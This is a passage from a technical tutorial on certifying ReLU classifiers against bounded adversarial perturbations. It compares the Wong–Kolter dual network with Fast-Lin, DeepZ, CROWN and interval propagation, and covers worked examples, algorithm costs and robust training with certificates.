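The product in front of c depends on the weights and the activation bounds, but not on c. We can therefore compute it once, with the identity matrix in place of c, and get the dual variables for any objective by combining columns. For a margin between two classes, ν is the difference between the columns for their logits.

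The same matrices also serve both signs of an objective. Every hidden unit needs a lower and an upper limit, and the upper limit on ẑ is minus the lower limit on −ẑ. Reversing the sign of c reverses the sign of every ν and changes nothing else, so one set of dual variables gives both limits:

```
lower:  −Σ νᵀb − xᵀν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ + Σ ℓ[ν]₊
upper:  −Σ νᵀb − xᵀν̂_1 + ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ − Σ ℓ[−ν]₊
```

The upper and lower bounds differ by 2ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ + Σ|ℓν|, where the sum runs over the unstable units in earlier layers. J is not linear in c, because it contains a norm and positive parts, so its sums must be computed separately for each objective.

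With any other α, the factors depend on the objective, so each objective and its negation need separate backward passes. This adds considerable computation for a network with thousands of hidden units, each needing a lower and an upper bound.

### The argument from conjugate functions

Wong and Kolter's second reason comes from an appendix, where they derive the dual again using conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function f is f\*(y) = max_v (yᵀv − f(v)). They represent the triangle by a function that is zero inside it and infinite outside. The conjugate of such a function is the maximum of a linear function over the triangle, and each unstable unit lowers the dual objective by

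```
max over the triangle of (ν̂z − νẑ)  =  max{ −ℓν, 0, u(ν̂ − ν) }.
```

The three entries are the values at the corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), since a linear function on a triangle has a maximum at a corner. A larger penalty gives a weaker bound.

No choice of α between 0 and 1 increases the penalty. The choice only has an effect when ν̂ is negative, and then ν = αν̂. The first entry becomes −ℓαν̂ and the third becomes u(1−α)ν̂. Neither is positive for any α in this range, so the penalty is zero. Wong and Kolter instead interpret u/(u−ℓ) as the largest α that does not increase the penalty, arguing that a larger value would add the term u(uν̂/(u−ℓ) − ν).

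The extra term appears in their formula inside a positive part [·]₊ that also contains a negative quantity. For example, with ℓ = −1, u = 1 and ν̂ = −1, raising α from 1/2 to 3/4 makes the extra term 1/4 and the other quantity −1/2. Their sum is −1/4, so the positive part is still zero. A penalty appears only when α exceeds 1, which makes the third entry positive, or falls below 0, which makes the first entry positive. The conjugate therefore recovers the range in Theorem 1, with no penalty anywhere in it.

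For positive ν̂, the conjugate determines the factor u/(u−ℓ). If ν varies freely, −ℓν increases with ν while u(ν̂−ν) decreases, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at ν = uν̂/(u−ℓ). The dual network already uses this factor for positive ν̂. The appendix therefore justifies the slope of the upper line, but using the same slope for the lower line is a separate decision.

Wong and Kolter's calculation also has a small gap. They look for the maximum only at the origin and on the part of the upper line between ẑ = 0 and ẑ = u, so they miss the corner (ℓ, 0). This is harmless for the values of ν that the dual network produces, but for other values their formula can understate the penalty. With ℓ = −1, u = 1 and ν̂ = ν = 1, the penalty is 1, but the formula gives 1/2.

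The corrected formula is valid for every ν, including values that no α can produce. For unit h in the earlier example, setting ν_h = 0 gives a penalty of 1 and passes nothing back, so the bound is m − 1, whereas the best α gives m − 5/4.

The slope α affects the bound only through what a unit passes back to earlier layers, so a rule that sets each unit's slope in isolation may not find the best slopes.

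### Fast-Lin: two parallel lines

The fixed slope makes the ReLU's linear lower bound parallel to the upper edge of the triangle:

```
u/(u−ℓ) · ẑ  ≤  max{ẑ, 0}  ≤  u/(u−ℓ) · (ẑ − ℓ).
```

The vertical distance between the two lines is −uℓ/(u−ℓ) everywhere. Between ẑ = ℓ and ẑ = u they enclose a parallelogram of area −uℓ, twice the area of the triangle.

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) worked from these two lines without forming a dual program. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, appeared at the same conference as Wong and Kolter's paper. In a network with one hidden layer, each output is a weighted sum of ReLUs. To bound an output from below, Fast-Lin replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. Because the lines are parallel, the sign of the weight affects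 only the constant term.

In a deeper network, Fast-Lin repeats the replacement layer by layer back to the input, as the dual network does. Salman and colleagues point out that the choice of line for each unit must then follow the sign of its accumulated coefficient, which combines all the paths from the unit to the output, not the sign of any single weight.

For the two-unit network, with s between −1 and 1 and margin m + z_a − z_b, the lines are s/2 and (s+1)/2. Substituting them gives

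```
m + s/2 − (s+1)/2  ≤  m + z_a − z_b  ≤  m + (s+1)/2 − s/2,
```

so the margin lies between m − 1/2 and m + 1/2. The lower limit is the optimum that the linear program found. The dependence on s cancels because both units use the same slope.

Fast-Lin's formula agrees with J term by term. Let A_i be the row of coefficients that multiplies ẑ_i in Fast-Lin's lower bound, and A_1 the row that multiplies the input. Then A_i = −ν_iᵀ in the hidden and output layers, and A_1 = −ν̂_1ᵀ.

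| Part of the bound | Fast-Lin | Dual network |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input | A_1 x | −xᵀν̂_1 |
| Biases | Σ A_{i+1} b_i | −Σ ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i |
| Constants of the upper lines | −Σ A_{i,j} ℓ_{i,j}, over unstable units with A_{i,j} < 0 | Σ ℓ_{i,j}[ν_{i,j}]₊ |
| Worst perturbation | −ε‖A_1‖₁ | −ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ |

The activation bounds agree too. Both methods compute the first layer's bounds exactly and then apply their formula one layer at a time, so identical bounds in one layer lead to identical bounds in the next. Weng and colleagues noted that the two frameworks "coincidentally produce the same procedure". They chose parallel lines for computational efficiency and referred readers to Wong and Kolter's appendix for the other justification.

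Wong and Kolter mainly use the procedure to train networks against the bound at a fixed ε, while Weng and colleagues use it to find the largest ε at which they can certify an image for a trained network. Weng and colleagues use binary search because ℓ, u and the slopes all change with ε. Wong and Kolter solve the same problem with Newton's method.

Weng and colleagues first state their certificate as a lower limit on the true logit minus an upper limit on the rival logit. They then note that bounding the difference directly can improve it, as the dual network does through c. In the two-unit network, suppose the true logit is m + z_a and the rival logit is z_b. Bounding them separately gives a lower limit of m − 1/2 on the true logit and an upper limit of 1 on the rival, which proves only that the margin is at least m − 3/2. Bounding the difference directly gives m − 1/2, because it accounts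 for the same s entering both logits.

### DeepZ: the same bound in a forward pass

A third method, DeepZ, computes the same bounds without a backward pass. Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented it in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. It comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by tracking sets of possible values. The sets DeepZ tracks are zonotopes, which are images of cubes under affine maps. Each unit's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of noise variables, which the units share and which lie between −1 and 1. At the start there is one noise variable η per pixel, and the pixel's value is x + εη.

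Linear layers map zonotopes to zonotopes exactly, but ReLUs don't. At an unstable unit, the band between the parallel lines offers a replacement that introduces a new noise variable η:

```
z = d·ẑ − (dℓ/2)(1 + η),      d = u/(u−ℓ),   −1 ≤ η ≤ 1.
```

Setting η = −1 gives the lower line and η = 1 gives the upper line. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can represent a band of constant height but not the triangle.

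The lower limit equals J term by term. The coefficient of z in the margin is −ν̂, so each new noise variable η contributes (ℓν/2)(1 + η), where ν = dν̂. The minimum of this contribution is ℓν, at η = 1, if ν is positive, and 0, at η = −1, if ν is negative. Both equal ℓ[ν]₊, the term that the unit adds to J. Likewise, the minimum over the pixel variables is −ε‖ν̂_1‖₁, and the constants give the other two terms.

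Salman and colleagues state that DeepZ and Fast-Lin give numerically identical bounds, and count a third verifier, Neurify, in the same group. The programs differ in other ways, since DeepZ accounts for floating-point rounding and Neurify adds a branch-and-bound search.

### CROWN and DeepPoly: a slope for each unit

If the two lines need not be parallel, the lower slope can vary from unit to unit. CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps the triangle's upper edge and chooses the lower line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU. For a line of slope α, this area is

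```
½ [ αℓ² + (1−α)u² ].
```

The expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |ℓ| and α = 0 otherwise. For ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the area is 4.5 with α = 0, 1.5 with the fixed slope of 3/4, and 0.5 with α = 1. The fixed slope always gives an area of u|ℓ|/2, the geometric mean of the areas at α = 0 and α = 1, so it is never the worst choice by this measure. When u = |ℓ|, all slopes give the same area.

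According to Salman and colleagues, the later verifier DeepPoly uses the same relaxation as CROWN and produces numerically identical bounds. Both methods amount to running the dual network with α set to 0 or 1 at each unstable unit, so Theorem 1 covers their bounds for ReLU networks.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on two large networks, CROWN's certified radius was 19 to 26 per cent larger on average than Fast-Lin's, but the computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Fast-Lin's upper and lower bounds on an output have the same coefficients on the input and differ only by a constant, while CROWN has to compute a separate set of coefficients for each bound.

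A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound, although it gives one in the following example. A single unit has ẑ = 2s − 1 and the margin is m + max{ẑ, 0}, where s again lies between −1 and 1. Here ℓ = −3 and u = 1, so CROWN sets α = 0 and obtains m, the true minimum. The fixed slope is 1/4, which gives the bound m − 3/4.

The two-unit network gives the opposite result. Both units have u = |ℓ| = 1, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1. The lower bound on the margin becomes m + s − (s+1)/2, whose minimum is m − 1, at s = −1. The fixed slope gives m − 1/2. With m = 0.8, the fixed-slope bound proves robustness and CROWN's does not. CROWN's rule chooses the slope by area at each unit separately, so it does not account for the cancellation between the two units.

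Substituting lines also works for other activation functions. Zhang and colleagues apply it to tanh, sigmoid and arctan, using tangents and chords as the two lines. When ℓ and u are both positive, for instance, tanh is concave on the interval, so any tangent lies above it and the chord lies below it. When the interval contains zero, the upper line passes through the left endpoint and is tangent to the curve on the positive side, at a point that a binary search can find. CROWN can also use quadratic bounds instead of lines.

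Instead of setting the slopes by a rule, one can optimise them by gradient ascent on J, clipping each α to [0, 1] after every step. On the two-unit network, starting from CROWN's α = 1, this raises the bound from m − 1 towards m − 1/2 as α falls to 1/2. Each objective can have its own slopes. The bounds on hidden units can too, and optimising those slopes also improves ℓ and u. The final bound can then exceed the optimum of the linear program built from the original ℓ and u. Optimising the slopes requires several passes per objective instead of one shared set of matrices. α,β-CROWN optimises the slopes α in this way, together with its multipliers β.

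## Computing the activation bounds layer by layer

Wong and Kolter use the dual network to compute the bounds ℓ and u on every hidden unit's pre-activation value ẑ. Like a margin, ẑ is a linear function of the previous layer's activations, so we can cut the network off at that unit's layer, treat the unit as the output and apply Theorem 1. This requires bounds only for the earlier layers, which lets us compute the bounds one layer at a time, from the first hidden layer towards the output.

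Setting c = I, the identity matrix, gives lower bounds for every unit in a layer at once. Upper bounds correspond to c = −I, and with the fixed slope, the same dual variables give these too.

### Algorithm 1

The bounds on the first hidden layer's pre-activations are exact because no ReLU comes before them. At the centre of the ball, the pre-activations are ẑ_2 = W_1x + b_1. Changing every pixel by up to ε shifts a unit's pre-activation by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, and some corner of the ball attains this shift in each direction.

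For later layers, the algorithm maintains three kinds of quantities. Wong and Kolter's pseudocode calls two of them ν̂ and ν, although they have the opposite sign from the variables in Theorem 1. To avoid confusion, we can call them P and Q:

- P equals −ν̂_1. It has a row for each input coordinate and a column for each unit in the layer being bounded. A column holds the coefficients of the inputs in that unit's linear bounds.
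- Q_j contains the rows of −ν_j that belong to the unstable units of layer j.
- γ_j is a single row, the contribution of the bias vector b_j.

Writing ‖P‖ for the row of ℓ1 norms of P's columns, and Q_{j,h} for the row of Q_j that belongs to unit h, the algorithm is:

```
P   = W_1ᵀ
γ_1 = b_1ᵀ
ℓ_2 = xᵀP + γ_1 − ε‖P‖
u_2 = xᵀP + γ_1 + ε‖P‖

for i = 2, …, k−1:

    use ℓ_i and u_i to classify the units of layer i, and form D_i

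    P   ← P D_i W_iᵀ
    γ_j ← γ_j D_i W_iᵀ                  j = 1, …, i−1
    Q_j ← Q_j D_i W_iᵀ                  j = 2, …, i−1

    γ_i = b_iᵀ
    Q_i = rows of D_i W_iᵀ for the unstable units of layer i

    ψ       = xᵀP + Σ_j γ_j
    ℓ_{i+1} = ψ − ε‖P‖ + Σ_j Σ_{h unstable} ℓ_{j,h} [−Q_{j,h}]₊
    u_{i+1} = ψ + ε‖P‖ − Σ_j Σ_{h unstable} ℓ_{j,h} [Q_{j,h}]₊
```

The last two lines compute J for c = I and −J for c = −I. In the final round, i = k−1, these lines bound the logits. To bound margins instead, we multiply W_{k−1}ᵀ and b_{k−1}ᵀ in that round by a matrix whose columns are the vectors c, one for each rival class.

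The bounds are valid by induction. The first hidden layer's bounds are exact. If the bounds up to layer i hold for every input in the ball, then the feasible set of the relaxed program for layer i+1 contains every value the network can produce there, so J is a valid bound by weak duality.

The updates in the middle of the loop avoid most of the computation. Bounding layer i+1 requires the product W_1ᵀD_2W_2ᵀ⋯D_iW_iᵀ, and bounding the next layer requires the same product with D_{i+1}W_{i+1}ᵀ appended. The algorithm stores the product and extends it at each layer instead of recomputing it from the first layer. Multiplying a row by W_iᵀ applies the original layer W_i to it without the bias, so a program can treat the rows of P and Q as a large batch of inputs and pass them forward through the network, multiplying by D_i in place of each ReLU.

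Reusing the product depends on the fixed slope. With any other α, the factors at unstable units can change when the algorithm moves to a new layer, and the old product can then no longer be used. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) states that, for a more general class of networks, a single forward pass yields all the bounds if every layer of the dual network is linear. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, also saves the products of weights and slopes and reuses them for the next layer.

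### Two large batches and a quadratic cost

Wong and Kolter identify the two steps that require the most computation. Computing P requires sending an identity matrix through the network, which is one forward pass for each input coordinate. Computing the Q_j requires one further pass for each unstable unit, starting at that unit's layer.

The biases take much less computation, because each bias vector needs only one pass. Their contribution to the bound is a plain sum, so the algorithm can add the terms together before propagating them. It can't do this with P, because the bound contains the absolute value of each entry. A column with entries 1 and −1 has the same sum as a column of two zeros, but its norm is 2 instead of 0. The positive parts [·]₊ cause the same problem for Q, so the algorithm has to propagate every row of P and Q separately.

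The number of passes is thus the number of input coordinates plus the number of unstable units. If each unit has a fixed number of incoming weights, the work in one pass is proportional to the number of units it goes through. When a fixed share of the units is unstable, doubling the number of units in every layer about doubles both the number of passes from the hidden layers and the time each pass takes. Wong and colleagues therefore describe the amount of work as quadratic in the number of hidden units in the worst case.

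Fully connected layers take even more computation, since a wider layer also gives each unit more incoming weights. Zhang and colleagues give the time complexity of CROWN as O(m²n³) for m layers of n units each. Bounding layer k takes about k multiplications of n × n matrices, at n³ operations each, and summing over the layers gives the factor m². Algorithm 1 has the same time complexity when most units are unstable, because round i updates matrices for all the earlier layers. An ordinary forward pass takes about mn² operations, so computing all the bounds takes roughly as many operations as mn forward passes, or one per hidden unit.

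Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, for example, has 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 units. When the algorithm bounds the second hidden layer for one image, P has 784 × 1,568 entries, or about 1.2 million, and Q_2 can have up to 3,136 × 1,568, or about 4.9 million. By comparison, the network produces only 4,804 hidden values per image. The slopes in D_i depend on the image, so each image needs its own matrices. For a batch of 50 images, the size used in training, these matrices take up to 1.2 gigabytes in single precision, not counting what the program stores to compute gradients.

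Wong and colleagues measured how time and memory use grew with the number of hidden units in a single convolutional layer with MNIST-sized inputs, adding filters to increase the number of units. Both grew quadratically, and the computation ran out of memory on one Titan X graphics card at about 50,000 units. In single precision, a square matrix with 50,000 rows takes up 10 of the card's 12 gigabytes.

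In the worst case, nearly all units are unstable. In the MNIST network that Wong and Kolter trained against their bound, few units in each hidden layer were unstable, and about 90% of the units in the third hidden layer were always inactive. Having fewer unstable units makes Q smaller and the bound tighter. But P has a row for every input coordinate regardless of how many units are stable, and Wong and Kolter considered the exact computation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, a dataset of full-sized photographs. Random projections can make the computation scale linearly by estimating the sums instead of computing every row.

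### Interval propagation

There is a much cheaper way to get limits for every unit. Interval propagation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value and computes the next layer's limits from those. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer then gives

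```
μ_new = W μ + b
r_new = |W| r
```

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new limits are μ_new − r_new and μ_new + r_new, and a ReLU simply replaces any negative limit by zero. The whole computation costs about as much as two forward passes, regardless of how many input coordinates or unstable units there are.

At the first hidden layer, r is ε for every pixel, so the limits are the same exact limits that Algorithm 1 starts from. The methods differ after that because interval propagation assumes that each unit can take any value in its interval, regardless of the other units' values, so it allows combinations that no single input produces. It does this even at always-active units, which the dual network handles exactly.

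Wong and Kolter tried interval propagation at ε = 0.05 on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units, one of those for which they drew the polytopes. The input has only two dimensions, so they could sample the ball densely and find the true ranges of the outputs.

| Output | True range | Interval propagation |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | [1.81, 1.85] | [−11.68, 13.47] |
| Second logit | [−1.33, −1.29] | [−16.36, 11.48] |

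Although the relaxed polytope nearly matches the true one here, the intervals are more than 600 times too wide. In the true ranges, the first logit exceeds the second by at least 3.10, so the network gives the same answer over the whole ball. The intervals allow the first logit to be 23.16 below the second.

A rough estimate reproduces the size of these intervals. The weights into a unit with n inputs have standard deviation 1/√n, so with 100 inputs a typical weight has absolute value 0.08. If all 100 inputs have the same radius, |W| multiplies it by about 8, or by about 4 if half of the units are inactive. Four such layers multiply the first hidden layer's radius of about 0.056 by about 256, which gives about 14 at the output, close to the half-widths of 12.6 and 13.9 in the table. In the actual network, most of the changes cancel because the weights have mixed signs, so the logits change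 little.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the verifier Neurify, describes the error at the output as exponential in the error introduced at each node. Neurify uses the same two parallel lines as Fast-Lin. Neurify's predecessor also carried linear expressions forwards, but replaced them with plain numbers at unstable units. On average, the parallel lines removed about 60% more of the overestimation than the older method did.

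Interval bounds do poorly on networks with random weights, and Wong and Kolter warn against reading too much into experiments with such networks. Gowal and colleagues agree that interval bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, but found that training can adapt a network so that the bounds become tight.

### A network bounded by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show where each method loses. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, so that the centre is (0, 0) and ε = 1. The hidden units p and q compute

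```
ẑ_p = x₁ + x₂,     ẑ_q = x₁ − x₂,     z_p = max{ẑ_p, 0},     z_q = max{ẑ_q, 0},
```

and the output is s = z_p + z_q. (In the earlier examples, s was an input.)

The true range of s is [0, 2]. The minimum is 0 because neither ReLU output can be negative and both are zero at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0. If both units are active, s = 2x₁. If only one is, s equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these exceeds 2, and the input (1, 1) reaches 2.

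**Interval propagation.** Both ẑ_p and ẑ_q lie between −2 and 2, so z_p and z_q lie between 0 and 2 and their sum lies in [0, 4]. The sum cannot reach 4, because that would require x₂ to be 1 for unit p and −1 for unit q at the same time.

**Fixed-slope bound.** Both units are unstable, with ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the fixed slope is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. The weights are W_1 = [1 1; 1 −1], with a semicolon between the rows, and W_2 = [1 1]. All biases are zero and so is the centre x, so only the last two terms of J remain. The dual pass for each limit is:

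```
                     lower limit (c = 1)      upper limit (c = −1)

ν_3 = −c             −1                       1
ν̂_2 = W_2ᵀ ν_3       (−1, −1)                 (1, 1)
ν_2 = ν̂_2 / 2        (−1/2, −1/2)             (1/2, 1/2)
ν̂_1 = W_1ᵀ ν_2       (−1, 0)                  (1, 0)

−ε‖ν̂_1‖₁             −1                       −1
Σ ℓ[ν_2]₊            0                        −2·(1/2) − 2·(1/2) = −2

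J                    −1                       −3
```

The first column gives the bound s ≥ −1, and the second gives −s ≥ −3, or s ≤ 3, so the fixed-slope interval is [−1, 3]. The second entry of ν̂_1 is zero in both columns because the contributions of x₂ through p and q cancel. Interval propagation does not account for this cancellation, so its upper limit is 4.

**Exact LP.** Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives

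```
z_p + z_q ≤ (ẑ_p + 2)/2 + (ẑ_q + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.
```

The relaxed program reaches its maximum of 3 at the input (1, 0) with z_p = z_q = 3/2. Its minimum is 0, because every triangle includes the constraint z ≥ 0. The exact LP bounds are therefore [0, 3]. The dual network's upper bound is the best this relaxation allows, and only its lower bound is too loose.

The loose lower limit comes from the choice of α. With separate lower slopes α_p and α_q, the lower-limit pass gives ν_2 = (−α_p, −α_q) and

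```
ν̂_1 = (−α_p − α_q, −α_p + α_q)

J   = −(α_p + α_q) − |α_p − α_q| = −2 max{α_p, α_q}.
```

With both slopes equal to 0, J is 0, which is the true minimum. The fixed slope of 1/2 gives −1. CROWN's rule sets α = 1 here, which gives −2.

The lower line z ≥ ẑ/2 allows z to be as low as −1 when ẑ = −2, although a ReLU output is never negative. Interval propagation replaces negative limits with zero, so it can produce the better lower limit even though it does not track how activations depend on the inputs.

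Setting α = 0 everywhere does not always help. In the earlier two-unit network, where two identical units cancelled, α = 0 gave m − 1, while the fixed slope gave the LP's optimum of m − 1/2. Setting α = 0 would also prevent Algorithm 1 from extending a single product from layer to layer.

### What a loose limit does to the next layer

A second hidden layer adds a unit v with input ẑ_v = s − 1. Each set of limits on s gives different bounds ℓ and u on ẑ_v, and so a different triangle for v, with area −ℓu/2.

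| Limits from | Range of s | ℓ and u for unit v | Area of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 2] | −1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Exact LP | [0, 3] | −1 and 2 | 1 |
| Interval propagation | [0, 4] | −1 and 3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed-slope bound | [−1, 3] | −2 and 2 | 2 |

Even the exact LP doubles the area, because the first layer's triangles let s reach 3. The fixed-slope bound has the largest triangle, with four times the area of the true one. Its interval and that of interval propagation both have width 4, but the area depends on the product of |ℓ| and u, which for a given width is largest when zero lies in the middle.

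The error can also change how the algorithm classifies a unit. Suppose the second layer has another unit, w, with ẑ_w = s. Its true range is [0, 2], so it is always active. Interval propagation and the exact LP both prove this, so under either method w needs no triangle. The fixed-slope bound allows ẑ_w = −1, so Algorithm 1 treats w as unstable. It then gives w a triangle of area 1.5 and adds a row to Q for every later layer.

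Any valid bounds can be used, so we can compute both kinds and keep the tighter one on each side. For unit v, interval propagation gives ℓ = −1 and the fixed-slope bound gives u = 2, which together match the exact LP. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) uses this combination for the hidden units in all its experiments. Interval propagation adds very little computation.

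The effect on a final margin can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take the margin m + z_w − z_v. In the real network, s is never negative, so z_w − z_v equals the smaller of s and 1, and the lowest margin is m. With Algorithm 1's own limits, the slopes are 3/4 at w and 1/2 at v, and the lines give

```
m + (3/4)s − (1/2)(s − 1 + 2) = m + s/4 − 1/2 ≥ m − 3/4,
```

because the backward pass proves only s ≥ −1. With the combined limits, w is always active and the upper line at v is 2s/3, so the bound becomes

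```
m + s − (2/3)s = m + s/3 ≥ m − 1/3.
```

For m = 0.5, the first bound is −0.25 and proves nothing, while the second is about 0.17 and proves robustness.

The limits from interval propagation alone give a slightly better final bound here. They put the upper line at v at 3s/4, which leaves m + s/4 and a bound of m − 1/4. Tightening u from 3 to 2 lowered the final bound because the line 2s/3 lies above 3s/4 when s is negative, and the fixed slope in the first layer does not rule out negative s. Tighter activation bounds never worsen the exact LP bound, since each new triangle lies inside the old one, but the fixed-slope bound has no such guarantee.

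Interval propagation can also be looser than the fixed-slope bound on both sides. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* uses another small network to compare two relaxations, again with inputs between −1 and 1. Two first-layer units receive x₁ − x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ + 1, and a second-layer unit receives −2 times the first output plus the second. Intervals give this unit an upper limit of 3, which assumes that the first output is 0 while the second is 3. But the second output is 3 only at the input (1, −1), where the first is 1. The linear program lowers the limit to 2.25. Calculating the fixed-slope bound gives the range [−0.75, 2.5], which is tighter on both sides than the [−2, 3] from intervals.

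Current verifiers use a faster method to decide where to run a slower one. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that first runs interval propagation through the whole network, then runs CROWN's backward passes only for the units that remain unstable. It skips the first layer, where intervals are exact, and any layer with no unstable units left. Units already proved stable keep their interval bounds. Tightening ℓ or u for these units would not change the later backward passes, which use only a stable unit's phase. In the network above, unit w would stay always active and never need a triangle.

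## Training a network against the bound

Bounding the margins of one image takes a few rounds of matrix products. For a small network, this is little enough computation to repeat at every training step, so Wong and Kolter put the bound in the training loss. Training then moves the weights towards values that make the network both accurate and easy to certify.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the loss at the training inputs themselves. Robust training minimises the loss at the worst point of the ball around each input x⁽ⁿ⁾ with label y⁽ⁿ⁾:

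```
minimise over θ    Σ_n  max_{‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε}  L( f_θ(x⁽ⁿ⁾ + Δ), y⁽ⁿ⁾ )
```

The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the verification problem, so a practical method has to replace it with an estimate. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the point a PGD attack finds, and this loss is a lower bound on the maximum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that this can mislead the optimiser, because the objective is too low wherever the attack misses the worst point. Training may then drift towards weights that weaken the attack without making the network more robust. An upper bound makes the objective too high wherever the bound is loose, so training tends to avoid weights that loosen it. Theorem 2 of Wong and Kolter gives such an upper bound.

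### Theorem 2

The theorem needs two properties of the loss L(v, y⋆), where v is the vector of logits and y⋆ the true class:

- Adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged (translation invariance).
- Raising a rival's logit, or lowering the true one, never reduces the loss (monotonicity).

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, equals log Σ_t exp(v_t − v_{y⋆}) and has both properties. The multiclass hinge loss and the zero-one loss, which counts errors, also have both. Squared error on the logits does not have both, because it changes when all the logits shift together.

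For such a loss, the theorem states that

```
max_{‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f_θ(x + Δ), y⋆ )  ≤  L( −J_ε(x, g_θ(e_{y⋆}1ᵀ − I)), y⋆ ).
```

For each rival class t, the matrix e_{y⋆}1ᵀ − I has a column equal to that rival's objective vector c, with +1 in position y⋆ and −1 in position t. The column for y⋆ is zero. J is therefore a vector with a lower bound J_t for each rival class and a zero for the true class.

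To prove the theorem, let Δ be any perturbation in the ball and let v = f_θ(x + Δ). Subtracting v_{y⋆} from every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The true class then has logit 0, and each other class t has logit v_t − v_{y⋆} = −cᵀv, the negative of the margin. By weak duality J_t ≤ cᵀv, so v_t − v_{y⋆} ≤ −J_t. Replacing each of these logits by −J_t therefore cannot lower it, and by monotonicity cannot lower the loss. The resulting loss does not depend on Δ, so it is an upper bound on the loss at every point of the ball.

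The right-hand side is the robust loss. For cross-entropy it becomes

```
log( 1 + Σ_{t ≠ y⋆} exp(−J_t) ),
```

so a training program can compute the vector −J and pass it to its usual loss function in place of the logits.

The robust loss can exceed the true worst-case loss because J_t may lie below the true minimum margin, and because the theorem combines the worst cases of all the rivals even if no single input produces them together. As an example of the second gap, suppose the true logit is 0 and two rivals have logits s and −s, with s between −1 and 1. No ReLU is involved, so both bounds are exact, with J = −1 for each rival. The robust loss is log(1 + 2e), or about 1.86. But s and −s cannot both be 1, and the highest loss at any actual input is log(1 + e + 1/e), or about 1.41. The second gap disappears for the hinge loss and the zero-one loss, which depend only on the strongest rival,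 so it affects training with cross-entropy but not the certified error.

### Gradients through the activation bounds

To train against the robust loss, we need its gradient with respect to the weights. The weights enter the dual network directly and also determine ℓ and u, which set the slopes u/(u−ℓ) and the constants of the upper lines. The computations use only matrix products, sums, absolute values, positive parts and one division per unstable unit, so standard software can differentiate through them.

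J stays continuous even when a small change in the weights switches a unit between active, inactive and unstable. As ℓ rises to zero, the slope u/(u−ℓ) tends to 1, the factor for an always-active unit, and the term ℓ[ν]₊ vanishes. As u falls to zero, the slope tends to 0, the factor for an always-inactive unit, and ν vanishes too. The robust loss has kinks, like the loss of any ReLU network, but gradient descent still works despite them.

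The gradient through ℓ and u can also stabilise units during training. The triangle of an unstable unit exceeds the ReLU by at most −uℓ/(u−ℓ). Let d be the slope u/(u−ℓ). Raising ℓ by a small amount ε reduces this maximum by about d²ε, and lowering u by ε reduces it by about (1−d)²ε. For ℓ = −1 and u = 3, the factors d² and (1−d)² are 9/16 and 1/16, so the reduction is nine times larger for ℓ, the limit closer to zero. Once ℓ reaches zero, the unit is stable and needs no triangle. Other terms of J can have the opposite effect on ℓ and u, since the network must still distinguish the classes.

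### Certificates, detection and certified distance

After training, the same vector J provides certificates. By Corollary 1, if J_t ≥ 0 for every rival class t, no input within ε of x changes the network's answer. (At exactly zero, a rival could tie with the true class but not beat it.) The certificate is valid for any ReLU network, however it was trained, though for most networks the entries of J are too low to certify much.

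Training with cross-entropy pushes the network towards such certificates. If the robust loss on an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), then every exp(−J_t) is below 1 and every J_t is positive, so the example has a certificate. A low training loss does not guarantee certificates for new images, so one has to compute J for each of them.

For a labelled test image, J uses the true class. A deployed classifier doesn't know the true class, so Corollary 2 uses the predicted class ŷ instead. If every J_t computed for ŷ is non-negative, this proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius ε around the input. The input therefore cannot be an adversarial example, since the network cannot misclassify it while correctly classifying an original x⋆ within ε of it.

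A detector that flags every input without this certificate therefore has no false negatives for attacks of size up to ε on correctly classified originals. It can still pass an image that the network misclassifies without any attack, and it provides no guarantee against larger perturbations. It also flags some harmless inputs. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST test set, the network misclassifies 1.80% of the images, and 5.82% are either misclassified or lack a certificate. The detector would thus flag between 4.02% and 5.82% of the unperturbed images, including 4.02% that are correctly classified.

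An adversary could raise that share. A certificate for x⋆ covers the ball around x⋆, but the detector checks the ball around the perturbed input, and that ball can extend up to 2ε from x⋆. An attack that fails to change the answer may still move the input close enough to a decision boundary to trigger the detector.

One can also ask for the largest ε at which an image has a certificate. This is a lower bound on its distance to the decision boundary, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Wong and Kolter find it with Newton's method, which repeatedly updates

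```
ε ← ε − J_ε / (dJ_ε/dε)
```

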